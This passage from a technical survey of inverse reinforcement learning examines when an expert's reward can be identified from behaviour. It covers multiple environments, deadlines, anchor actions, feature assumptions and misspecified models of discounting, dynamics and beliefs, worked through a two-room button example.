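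In each remaining state, the learner then offers the expert a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state forever with probability α and to the best state forever otherwise. The learner adjusts α after each choice to find the point where the expert is indifferent, which places the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Each new environment halves the uncertainty about every state's reward, so seven more are enough to locate all the rewards to within 1 percent of the range. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

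The scale and the constant stay undetermined, as they always do for this kind of expert. Two soft-optimal policies can determine the scale as well, if we know the temperature. Two settings chosen without gambles also reveal much less about an expert who always takes the best action. If the expert presses button 1 under the original wiring and button 2 after the swap, we learn only that 0.9 times the room premium is at least as large as the absolute value of the button premium.

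Few experimenters can impose any dynamics they want. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. They tested this on mazes of 100 squares where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5.

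*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to soft-optimal experts and finite demonstrations. The method first cycles through the available settings to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the setting where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the worst loss across the available settings provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of settings. For a setting that is not available, the guarantee has an extra term for the parts of the reward that no available setting reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term.

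In a test with 100 small mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. That version skipped the first phase, which the proof requires, so the theory does not yet explain the best results. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

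One well-chosen setting can sometimes reveal more about the reward than a poorly chosen one studied at length. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features in different layouts. A reward learned in one grid works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail in the first, even if it was learned from unlimited feedback.

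### The reward has to stay the same

All these methods assume that the reward is the same in every setting. Suppose the patient expert has the button reward, and the impatient expert has a different reward, with a button premium of 0.770 and no preference between the rooms. They press button 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.684, exactly as two experts with the room reward would. If we assume a shared reward, we wrongly conclude that both experts like room A and are indifferent to the buttons. We can't detect this error from the data, because the room reward fits them perfectly.

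Differences between the experts' rewards are easier to detect in larger problems. In a maze with 100 cells and four moves in each, two policies give 600 independent numbers, while a reward has only 399 unknowns apart from the constant. If the experts' rewards differ, usually no single reward fits both policies exactly, and a misfit larger than sampling error can explain is evidence against a shared reward. The two-room example has only one more equation than unknowns. A shared reward therefore requires only that the log-odds in room A minus those in room B be the same for both experts, and this pair meets that condition.

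Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while its environment changes, as happens constantly in finance. It is easier to believe that one investor kept the same preferences after a tax change than that two investors have the same preferences. But we must observe the investor long enough to estimate their policies before and after the change, and the longer that takes, the more likely their preferences are to change.

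## Which assumptions identify the reward from a single setting?

With one expert in one setting, the policy leaves one number per state undetermined, so we need an assumption to determine those numbers. We can assume that the reward depends only on the state (as AIRL does), that the expert faces a known deadline, that we already know the reward for one action in every state, or that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each of these can identify the reward up to a constant if it is true. We can sometimes tell from the data that the assumed deadline or features are wrong, but never that the assumed rewards for one action in each state are wrong.

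### A known last step

Suppose the expert in the two-room example presses a button a fixed number of times, knows that number, and gains nothing from the room it ends up in. On every press before the last, an expert with the button reward and an expert with the room reward both choose button 1 with probability 0.8. The last press cannot affect any later reward, so the expert with the room reward has no preference and chooses button 1 with probability 0.5, while the expert with the button reward still chooses it with probability 0.8.

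The last press is like a press by an expert with a discount factor of 0. Its log-odds equal the button premium, and subtracting them from the earlier log-odds leaves 0.9 times the room premium. But each episode contains only one last press, so we need 10,000 episodes to observe 10,000 of them, whereas a problem that never ends needs only one long record.

The method depends on the reward staying the same throughout the episode. If it can change, an expert whose probability drops from 0.8 to 0.5 on the last press might have the button reward but stop valuing the button at the end. Cao and colleagues show that when the reward can vary over time, one number per state remains undetermined at every step.

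We also need to know what the final state is worth. If the expert with the room reward receives another 1.540 for ending in room A, it presses button 1 with probability 0.8 until the end, just as an expert with the button reward would. The same happens if we stop recording after ten presses but the expert expects to continue. If we then treat the end of our data as the expert's deadline, we will wrongly conclude that it has the button reward.

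### When a deadline is enough

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with a deadline, deterministic dynamics and no reward for the final state. From a fixed start, we can infer the total reward of every path, up to a constant, from the expert's behaviour, as in the maximum-entropy path model. They call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that we can also infer the rewards of individual steps, up to a constant.

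Without discounting, a path's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its state-action pairs, each multiplied by the number of times the pair occurs in the path. Each path therefore gives one linear equation. We can solve for the individual rewards if the matrix of counts has as many linearly independent rows as there are state-action pairs.

The altitude charges in the taxi example cancelled because the trips had the same first and last states. If paths have a fixed length and can end in any state, a non-constant potential changes the total reward of some paths more than others, so we can detect the potential from the expert's behaviour.

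Kim and colleagues prove a general condition for environments where the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. The reward is identifiable under some deadline if and only if there is a number T₀ such that, from some possible first move, the agent could be at any pair after exactly T₀ steps. Any deadline of at least 2T₀ is then long enough. Equivalently, the lengths of all loops in the environment must have no common divisor greater than 1. We can check this in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

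The reward can't be identified on the chessboard grid because every loop has an even length. Letting the agent stay on one square fixes this by creating a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences to build a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is.

### Deadlines with random outcomes

With random dynamics, the reward can remain completely unidentified even when there is a deadline. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment where every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert then chooses all actions equally often, whichever state it prefers.

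Cao and colleagues extend the deadline result to random dynamics and to any known reward g for the final state. Let v(s) be the soft value at the last decision. Then

r(s, a) = v(s) + λ log π_last(a | s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

This leaves one unknown per state, v(s), and the earlier decisions supply equations for it. At each time t and for every action a,

Vₜ(s) = r(s, a) − λ log πₜ(a | s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

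If we choose a sequence of actions and apply this equation repeatedly, we can write the starting value V₀(s₀) as a known number plus a weighted sum of the v(s). The weight on v(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under that sequence. Every sequence must give the same V₀(s₀), so setting the expressions for different sequences equal gives linear equations for v.

In the two-room example, two presses starting from room A are enough to identify the reward. Suppose the expert presses button 1 with probability 0.8 the first time and 0.5 the second time. Starting with button 1 gives V₀(A) = 1.9 v(A) + log(0.5/0.8), and starting with button 2 gives V₀(A) = v(A) + 0.9 v(B) + log(0.5/0.2). Setting these equal gives v(A) − v(B) = 1.540, the room reward. The theorem of Kim and colleagues guarantees identification only from five presses, so its bound can be higher than necessary.

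Cao and colleagues require the environment to have two properties, full access and full action-rank. Full access means that every state can occur at the last decision. Full action-rank means that there are as many linearly independent vectors of expected visits as there are states. In an environment with full access, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the environment also has full action-rank.

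The three-room example lacks full action-rank. Button 2 leads to A or B with equal probability, so after the start, every sequence of presses gives A and B the same expected number of visits. The deadline therefore doesn't help us learn whether the expert prefers A or B.

Behavior under a deadline can also show that an assumption is wrong. Two presses from a fixed start give three independent probabilities, and there are three unknown rewards apart from the additive constant. A third press adds two probabilities but no new unknowns. If no reward that stays the same over time fits all five probabilities, then the reward changed, the expert was planning for a different deadline, or the expert was not soft-optimal.

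### An action whose reward we know

Economists usually assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state, and they often set it to zero. Building on the work of Magnac and Thesmar, Kang proves that this assumption is enough to determine the rewards of the other actions.

First, the log-probabilities give the difference between each action's Q and the anchor's:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)

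Here a₀ is the anchor action in state s, and the temperature is 1. Second, since Q(s, a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀ | s), the equation for Q at the anchor becomes an equation for V alone:

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

This gives one linear equation per state, and because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Third, we can use V and Q to calculate the reward of any action as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P V.

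In the two-room example, suppose button 2 is the anchor, with a reward of zero in both rooms. Button 2 always leads to B, so V(B) = 1.609 + 0.9 V(B), which gives V(B) = 16.094, and V(A) is the same. Q is then 14.485 for button 2 and 15.871 for button 1, so the reward for button 1 is 15.871 − 0.9 × 16.094 = 1.386. This is the button reward, and the method returns it whatever the expert's true reward is. If the expert has the room reward, the inferred reward predicts the wrong room after the electrician swaps the wires.

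The method works if the anchor values are right. An expert with the room reward gets 1.540 for pressing button 2 in A and 0 for pressing it in B. Putting these numbers into the same equations returns the room reward.

### Where anchor values come from

Some applications have outside evidence for the anchor's reward. Kang notes that in John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and the replacement cost is part of the model's specification.

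Leaving for good can also be an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers by Lee and co-authors, which assumes that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero and never returns. Stopping therefore has a total value of zero, so V(s) = −log π(stop | s). If 5 percent of readers stop at a given chapter, continuing access to the story is worth 3.0 to them there. Lee and co-authors used the recovered rewards to simulate different pricing policies, such as letting readers wait for free access.

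Setting the value of stopping to zero everywhere assumes that the alternatives to reading are equally attractive at every chapter. This seems reasonable for readers, but less so for a firm deciding whether to close, because a firm with more machinery has more to sell if it closes.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites a result of Berry and Tamer that the discount factor is identifiable for a monopolist that can permanently leave its market, if we also know its reward for staying in the market in one state. The exit probabilities already give V in every state, so the discount factor is the only unknown left in the equation for staying in the market in that state.

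### Is the anchor a harmless normalisation?

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", arguing that it fixes the reward's location without limiting the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives the wrong reward even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

Kang is right that the assumption does not limit the policies the model can fit. It fixes one reward value per state, and the expert's behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, so every policy that gives all actions a positive probability fits some reward with the assumed anchor values. We can therefore never detect a wrong anchor from the expert's behaviour in that setting. The assumption does limit the preferences the model can represent. For example, if button 2 earns zero in both rooms, the model cannot represent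 an expert who likes being in A whichever button it presses.

The choice of anchor can greatly change the inferred reward. The table shows the rewards that follow from four assumptions about the same expert, and what each reward predicts after the electrician swaps the wires. Each reward depends only on the room and the button, so rewiring does not change it.

| Assumption | Button 1 in A | Button 2 in A | Button 1 in B | Button 2 in B | Chance of going to A, swapped wiring |
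|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button 2 earns 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Staying in the same room earns 0 | 0 | −13.863 | 13.863 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Changing rooms earns 0 | 0.730 | 0 | 0 | −0.730 | 0.48 |
| Button 2 earns 1.540 in A and 0 in B | 1.540 | 1.540 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

All four rewards give the observed probability of 0.8 under the original wiring. The seemingly harmless second assumption implies that the expert intensely dislikes room A and presses button 1 only because it likes the button even more than it dislikes the room.

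*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* describes a broader family of such assumptions, which fix the average reward over actions in each state, weighted by a reference policy. An anchor is the special case that puts all the weight on one action. Another common choice is to weight the actions equally and set the average to zero. In the two-room example, this gives the button reward minus a constant, as EnergyFlow's centring does, so it leads to the same wrong prediction if the expert has the room reward.

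### Predictions that survive a wrong anchor

Some predictions are correct even if the anchor is wrong. Suppose we subtract 1 from the expert's reward for each press of button 1, without changing the wiring. The log-odds of pressing it fall from 1.386 to 0.386, and the probability falls to 0.60, whether the expert has the button reward, the room reward or any other compatible reward. Compatible rewards differ by potential shaping under the current dynamics, and subtracting the same penalty from each leaves that difference unchanged, so they still produce the same policy.

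The soft value the expert loses to the fine doesn't depend on the anchor either. Shaping adds the same amount to the soft value before and after the fine, so it cancels in the difference, and the loss in this example is 7.05 under every compatible reward. We can also predict what happens if someone removes an action, because the compatible rewards still differ only by shaping on the remaining actions. Prediction can fail if the dynamics or the discount factor change, because the old shaping term then no longer has the form that leaves behaviour unchanged.

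*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting behaviour and welfare under counterfactual changes when the reward itself is not identifiable. The conditions cover a broad class of changes, including changes to the available choices and changes that do more than add a fixed amount to the reward. In the paper's two applications, firms entering and leaving a market and farmers choosing how to use land, the data determine some predictions but not others.

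Setting one action's reward to zero as an anchor can affect predictions and the estimates of other parameters. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* cites 2014 papers by Norets and Tang and by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki for this.

We can predict the effect of adding a known amount to a single agent's reward, but not always when several agents interact. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, explains that each firm responds to its rivals' behaviour much as it responds to the dynamics. A government subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, so its rival faces something like a change in the dynamics, as in our swapped-wiring example. The effect of the subsidy is then no longer identifiable, even though its amount is known.

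*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) proves that if a prediction changes with the normalisation, the data cannot determine that prediction for some true rewards. If researchers impose a normalisation and report a single number for such a prediction, the number depends on the normalisation they chose. A prediction that is the same under every normalisation can still be ambiguous for other reasons.

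### Rewards built from known features

The third route is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which may rule out the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra to characterise when such rewards are identifiable for a soft-optimal expert acting over a finite horizon, and demonstrates the results on a grid.

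A similar test works without a deadline. It uses a matrix with one row for each state-action pair. The first K columns hold the features, and the other |S| columns hold one shaping term for each state s, computed with v equal to 1 in s and 0 elsewhere. If the matrix has rank K + |S|, no nonzero combination of features equals a shaping term, so the policy determines the weights exactly.

In the two-room example, either the room feature or the button feature passes this test on its own. With both, the matrix has four columns but only rank 3, because the shaping column for room A equals the room feature minus 0.9 times the button feature.

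The weights can remain undetermined even when there are many more observations than weights. Suppose there are 100 rooms, each with 100 buttons, one leading to each room, and the only two features are being in room A and pressing the button for A. The policy then provides 9,900 independent numbers for two weights. But the shaping column for A equals the first feature minus 0.9 times the second, so these numbers don't determine the weights.

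Sometimes a small irregularity in the environment is enough to tell two features apart. If the features are the grid robot's choice of north over south and how far north it is, only the walls make the weights identifiable. Nearly all the information about how to divide the reward between the two features then comes from the robot's behaviour at the walls.

The data can contradict a set of features. For example, probabilities of 0.8 in room A and 0.6 in room B would contradict either the room feature or the button feature alone. When the probability is 0.8 in both rooms, choosing between the two features requires information about the expert beyond its behaviour in this setting.

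*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers more general assumptions about the reward's structure, based on sparsity and rank. A sparse reward is zero for most state-action pairs. Assuming sparsity does not identify the reward in the two-room example, because no compatible reward has more than two zeros and all four rewards in the table above have exactly two.

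### Rules that only choose a representative

Some methods use a mathematical rule, rather than an assumption about the expert, to choose one compatible reward. They don't claim that the expert is likely to have that reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* chooses the compatible reward with the smallest average squared value, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action in the long run.

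For our expert, this rule gives a button premium of 0.77 and a room premium of 0.69, the same reward as gradient ascent started from zero weights. It assigns a premium to both the button and the room because two moderate premiums have a smaller average square than one large one. The least-squares rule of Cao and colleagues, which minimises the reward's dependence on actions, gives the room reward instead. Each rule gives a unique reward that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but the two rewards lead to different predictions for the swapped wiring.

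The paper's abstract states that its framework "resolves this ambiguity", but the introduction describes the least-squares step more carefully, as selecting a representative. The statistical guarantees also concern the distance between the estimate and this representative, the least-squares reward. With a d-dimensional state and a soft Q-function of smoothness β, the squared error shrinks roughly like N to the power −2β/(d + 2β), where N is the number of observations. For two dimensions and β = 2, a thousand times more data reduces the squared error by a factor of about 100. If the expert has the room reward, however, the estimate converges to the wrong reward.

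The smallest-square rule can give different rewards for the same expert when the wiring changes. Suppose the expert has the room reward, so it doesn't care about either button itself. Under the original wiring, the rule gives button 1 a premium of 0.77. After the swap, the expert usually presses button 2 to reach A, and the rule gives that premium to button 2 instead.

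## What happens when the model of the expert is wrong?

All the positive results so far assume that we know the rule that turns the expert's reward into behaviour, including the expert's discount factor, temperature and beliefs about the dynamics. If we have the rule wrong, the inferred reward can fit the behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong scale, rank outcomes in the wrong order, or be the exact opposite of the true reward.

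Suppose we know that the expert in the two-room example cares only about the room. The table shows the premium for room A that we infer from the same probability of 0.8 under different assumptions about the expert. Each row after the first changes one of the first row's assumptions.

| What we assume about the expert | Inferred room premium |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, discount factor 0.9, temperature 1 | 1.540 |
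| Discount factor 0.5 | 2.773 |
| Temperature 2 | 3.081 |
| Pays a penalty on squared probabilities instead of getting an entropy bonus | 0.667 |
| Thinks that each button leads to the wrong room one time in four | 3.081 |
| Thinks that the wires are swapped | −1.540 |
| Tries to get as little reward as possible | −1.540 |

### A maximiser and its mirror image

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the case where the observer knows nothing about how the expert plans. It describes the expert's planning by a "planner", a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The observer has to split the observed policy into a planner and a reward, but every reward can be paired with some planner that produces that policy. For example, a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy can be paired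 with any reward.

A less contrived pair reverses both the planner and the reward. Suppose being in room A lowers the expert's reward by 1.540, and the expert minimizes its expected reward minus entropy. Its Q-values are then the negatives of the original expert's. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q), so it also presses button 1 with probability 0.8.

Observing the expert in more settings does not resolve this ambiguity. After the electrician swaps the wires, the maximiser and the minimiser both switch to button 2, and they also behave identically under any other dynamics or discount factor. Someone who only wants to predict the expert can use either pair. But an assistant that wants to give the expert what it likes should take the expert to room A in one case and keep the expert out in the other.

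The potential damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and co-authors showing that, for any policy the assistant follows, its loss under some candidate reward is at least half the largest possible loss. If the rewards in our example lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 20, from getting −1 at every step when 1 was available. The assistant therefore risks a loss of at least 10 under any policy.

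### Does simplicity choose the right pair?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as we usually do when several fit equally well, does not select the true pair of planner and reward. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can also turn the policy into a useless compatible pair. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does with a planner that maximises immediate reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair is more complex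 because it has to specify, for instance, which of a person's habits are mistakes and which are tastes.

That last step is the weakest. The shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might work by computing what the person wants and how they pursue it. The true pair would then be as simple as any other, and the useless pairs slightly longer. Human psychology is complicated, but this makes the policy complicated too. The same argument may also count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, where it still seems a good guide. We could split the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws in equally useless ways, for example with laws that list every event. However, people may not have anything like a single reward in their heads, in which case the shortest program may not contain a planner and a reward.

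The mirror-image pair is harder to dismiss because it needs only two extra minus signs, so even if the true pair is the simplest, its opposite is nearly as simple. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the difference between languages can be arbitrarily large, so a margin of two minus signs is too small to rely on.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone cannot supply. Even the weak assumption that the expert usually does better than chance by its own standards rules out a planner that minimises reward, though many other planners remain. They point out that people often agree when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

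### Which errors does the soft-optimal model tolerate?

Most of the methods in earlier sections make the strong assumption that the expert is soft-optimal. Real people are not exactly soft-optimal, so we need to know how wrong this assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines when a wrong model of the expert still leads to a reward equivalent to the true one. Suppose the expert follows rule g, but we assume rule f. If the true reward is R, we observe the policy g(R) and infer some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed rule f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f differs from g, that f can explain every policy that g produces, and that f leads to an equivalent reward when it is the correct rule.

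Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. The stricter one requires the rewards to rank all policies in the same order in the given environment, while the looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

By the stricter standard, the soft-optimal model is robust only to a wrong temperature. A model in which the expert always takes the best action is not robust to any error by either standard.

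A wrong temperature changes only the scale of the inferred reward, but the scale matters when we combine the reward with a known amount. For example, the earlier fine of 1 for each press of button 1 lowers the probability of pressing it from 0.8 to 0.60 at temperature 1, but only to 0.71 at temperature 2. We can therefore infer the expert's temperature from its response to a known fine.

We can infer a false preference even when the expert's rule is close to the one we assume. Like a soft-optimal expert, a Boltzmann-rational expert at temperature 1 chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), but it calculates Q as if it will act perfectly from the next step onward. In the earlier road example, where two of three equally good routes share their first stretch, a soft-optimal driver takes the shared stretch two thirds of the time and a Boltzmann-rational driver takes it half the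 time. If we assume that the Boltzmann-rational driver is soft-optimal, we conclude that the separate route is better than the other two by log 2, or about 0.69, although all three are equally good.

By the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is more robust. It leads to the right optimal policies whenever the expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. A soft-optimal expert may not take the optimal actions most often. For example, if the separate route were slightly better than the other two, the soft-optimal driver would still usually take the shared stretch.

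Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. The expert presses button 1 with probability 0.502 if the room premium is 0.01, and with probability 0.498 if it is −0.01, so opposite rewards produce almost the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model has this weakness, though they note that their proof concerns only rewards close to zero, where the expert is nearly indifferent to what happens.

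More realistic models of people can reduce these errors. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. We could also try to learn the model from data, but Shah and co-authors found significant practical difficulties when they learned it in a separate step from the reward.

### Actions that the expert never takes

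An entropy bonus is only one possible reason for an expert to vary its choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the result that identifies the reward up to potential shaping depends on this bonus. The result can fail if the expert randomises for a different reason.

Suppose the expert pays a penalty of half the sum of its squared action probabilities. Like the entropy bonus, this favours spreading choices evenly. If the Q-values of two actions differ by Δ, the expert takes the better one with probability (1 + Δ)/2, as long as Δ is at most 1. In the two-room example, a probability of 0.8 then implies that Δ is 0.6, so

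button premium + 0.9 × room premium = 0.6

The total was 1.386 with the entropy bonus. The inferred reward is different, but potential shaping is still the only ambiguity.

This changes once Δ is greater than 1, because the expert then never takes the worse action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. With the entropy bonus, the expert takes the better action 88 percent of the time, from which we can infer that the rewards differ by 2. With the squared penalty, it always takes the better action, as it would for any difference of 1 or more. We can therefore lower the unused action's reward by any amount without changing the expert's behaviour, and this change to the reward is not potential shaping.

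The entropy bonus keeps every action's probability above zero because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Raising an action's probability p slightly increases −p log p at the rate −log p − 1, which exceeds any fixed loss of reward when p is small enough. We can therefore infer how bad an action is from how rarely a soft-optimal expert takes it. The slope of the squared penalty stays finite, so a bad enough action gets zero probability.

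Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the penalty is differentiable, every compatible reward is the sum of the slope of the penalty at the expert's behaviour, potential shaping, and arbitrary reductions in the reward for actions the expert never takes. If the expert takes every action in every state, there are no such reductions, so compatible rewards differ only by potential shaping.

### Limits on what the expert may do

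Safety constraints add another ambiguity, even with the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider the same two actions with a rule that the expert may take the better one at most 75 percent of the time. Without the rule, the expert would take it 88 percent of the time, so it stops at the 75 percent limit. Any reward difference of at least log 3, or about 1.10, would produce the same behaviour.

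An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of 1.10 instead of 2. This fits the behaviour perfectly, because a binding constraint has the same effect as a fine on the restricted action, and the inferred reward includes the fine. If someone then lifts the rule, the observer still predicts that the expert will take that action 75 percent of the time, when the actual rate rises to 88 percent.

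If we know the constraints and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, we may still be able to identify it. The features must not be able to reproduce potential shaping or the costs that the constraints limit, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a rank test for this. We can also be wrong about which options the expert has. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and co-authors showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

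### A wrong discount factor

Suppose our expert has the room reward and a discount factor of 0.9, but we assume 0.5. We believe that the expert gives less weight to the next room, so we need a larger room premium to explain the same log-odds:

1.386/0.5 = 2.773 instead of 1.386/0.9 = 1.540

The inferred premium has the right sign but is 1.8 times too large. If we keep the wrong discount factor when we predict the expert's behavior after the electrician swaps the wires, the two errors cancel, and we correctly predict that the expert goes to room A with probability 0.80. If we instead use the inferred premium with the correct discount factor, we predict 0.92.

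A wrong model does unusually little harm in the two-room example because each press affects the reward only one step later. In larger problems, actions have consequences at different delays, and the error grows with the delay. Suppose a lobby has three doors. One leads to room C in one step, another leads to room D in ten steps, and the third leads straight out. The expert receives a reward of 2 in C, 1 in D and nothing elsewhere, and makes no choices after the lobby.

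When the expert's discount factor is 0.9, its log-odds of choosing C over leaving are 1.8, and its log-odds of choosing D over leaving are 0.349. If we assume a discount factor of 0.5 and know that only C and D have rewards, we infer a reward of 3.6 for C and 357 for D. This reverses the order of the two rewards, and using the same wrong discount factor for predictions no longer keeps them accurate. If someone shortens the corridor so that D is also one step away, the expert chooses C about 2.5 times as often as D, but we predict that it will almost always choose D.

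Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward is unrestricted and actions ever affect the next state, any error in the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. They also measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite rewards are 1 apart. With any such error, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward.

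The two-room example shows why. If we assume a discount factor of 0.89, the compatible rewards satisfy

button premium + 0.89 × room premium = 1.386

One solution is a room premium of −300 and a button premium of 268.386. With the true discount factor of 0.9, this reward gives log-odds of −1.614, so an expert would press button 1 with probability 0.17 instead of 0.8. The two large premiums nearly cancel, so the small error in the discount factor reverses which button the expert prefers.

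This is a worst case, and assumptions about the reward can rule it out. With a discount factor of 0.89 in the lobby example, we would infer rewards of 2.02 and 1.12 instead of 2 and 1. Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis carries over to more general definitions that allow restrictions on the reward, but the lobby example shows that a strong enough restriction can prevent a small error in the model from causing a large error in the inferred reward.

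The discount factor can sometimes be inferred from the data. Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord, who showed in 2020 that it is identifiable if the reward satisfies certain restrictions and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. They also cite Yao and co-authors, who showed in 2024 that both the rewards and the discount factors can be identified by observing experts with different planning horizons.

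### Wrong dynamics

Errors in the dynamics can also be mild or severe. If each button leads to the wrong room one time in ten but we assume the buttons always work, we infer a room premium of 1.540 instead of the correct 1.925. Skalse and Abate prove that, as with the discount factor, even an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can lead to a bad answer if the reward can depend on the next state.

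We can see the problem by adapting one of their examples. A robot on a grid tries to move right, but the floor is slippery, and it lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. If we assume that its moves are exact, it never lands diagonally in our model, so any reward for a diagonal landing fits equally well. Suppose we infer a reward of 1 for landing directly to the right and −2 for each diagonal. Moving right is worth 1 in our model, but on the real floor it is worth (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1 on average. If the robot slipped only one time in a hundred, the diagonal penalty would have to be more than 99 for moving right to have a negative average value.

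A better model of how people choose between actions does not solve this problem. Skalse and Abate show that every rule that depends on the reward only through the optimal Q-values has the same weakness.

### What the expert believes

The expert's choices depend on what it believes about the dynamics, which may differ from the truth. Suppose our expert has the room reward and believes that button 1 leads to room A with probability b₁ and button 2 with probability b₂, whichever room it is in. Its log-odds of pressing button 1 are then

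0.9 × (b₁ − b₂) × room premium

The behaviour reveals only the product of the belief and the preference. An expert who thinks the buttons often fail must like room A more to press button 1 as often as an expert who trusts the buttons. An expert who presses button 1 just as often but thinks the wires are swapped must prefer room B.

Rawat and Rust conclude in their 2026 survey that we generally cannot identify the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs together from behaviour alone. In the two-room example, the policy provides only two numbers, but there are nine unknowns: one discount factor, four rewards and four beliefs about where each button leads from each room.

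Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. We can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. It is more plausible for someone who has pressed the buttons thousands of times than for someone whose environment has just changed.

Watching the expert in several settings can also mislead us if the expert has a false belief. Suppose the electrician swaps the wires without telling an expert who has the room reward. Until it notices, the expert keeps pressing button 1 with probability 0.8. If we assume that it knows about the swap, the data from before and after both fit the button reward exactly, and we conclude that the expert doesn't care which room it is in. If we see only its behaviour after the swap and assume that it cares only about the room,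 we conclude that it prefers room B. Tran and colleagues warn of a related problem in travel data, where the inferred reward can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs if the model leaves out relevant states.

If we know the reward, we can infer the expert's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players' serves, in which Anderson and co-authors assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, Anderson and co-authors can infer from the choice of serve direction how the player thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. In our example, if we knew that the room premium was 1.540, a probability of 0.8 would imply that b₁ − b₂ is 1, so the expert must be certain that the buttons work.

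An expert may also still be learning while we watch. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer such an agent's reward in problems with many steps. It builds on earlier work on how a robot can help a person who is learning a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. That work did not explicitly infer the person's reward.

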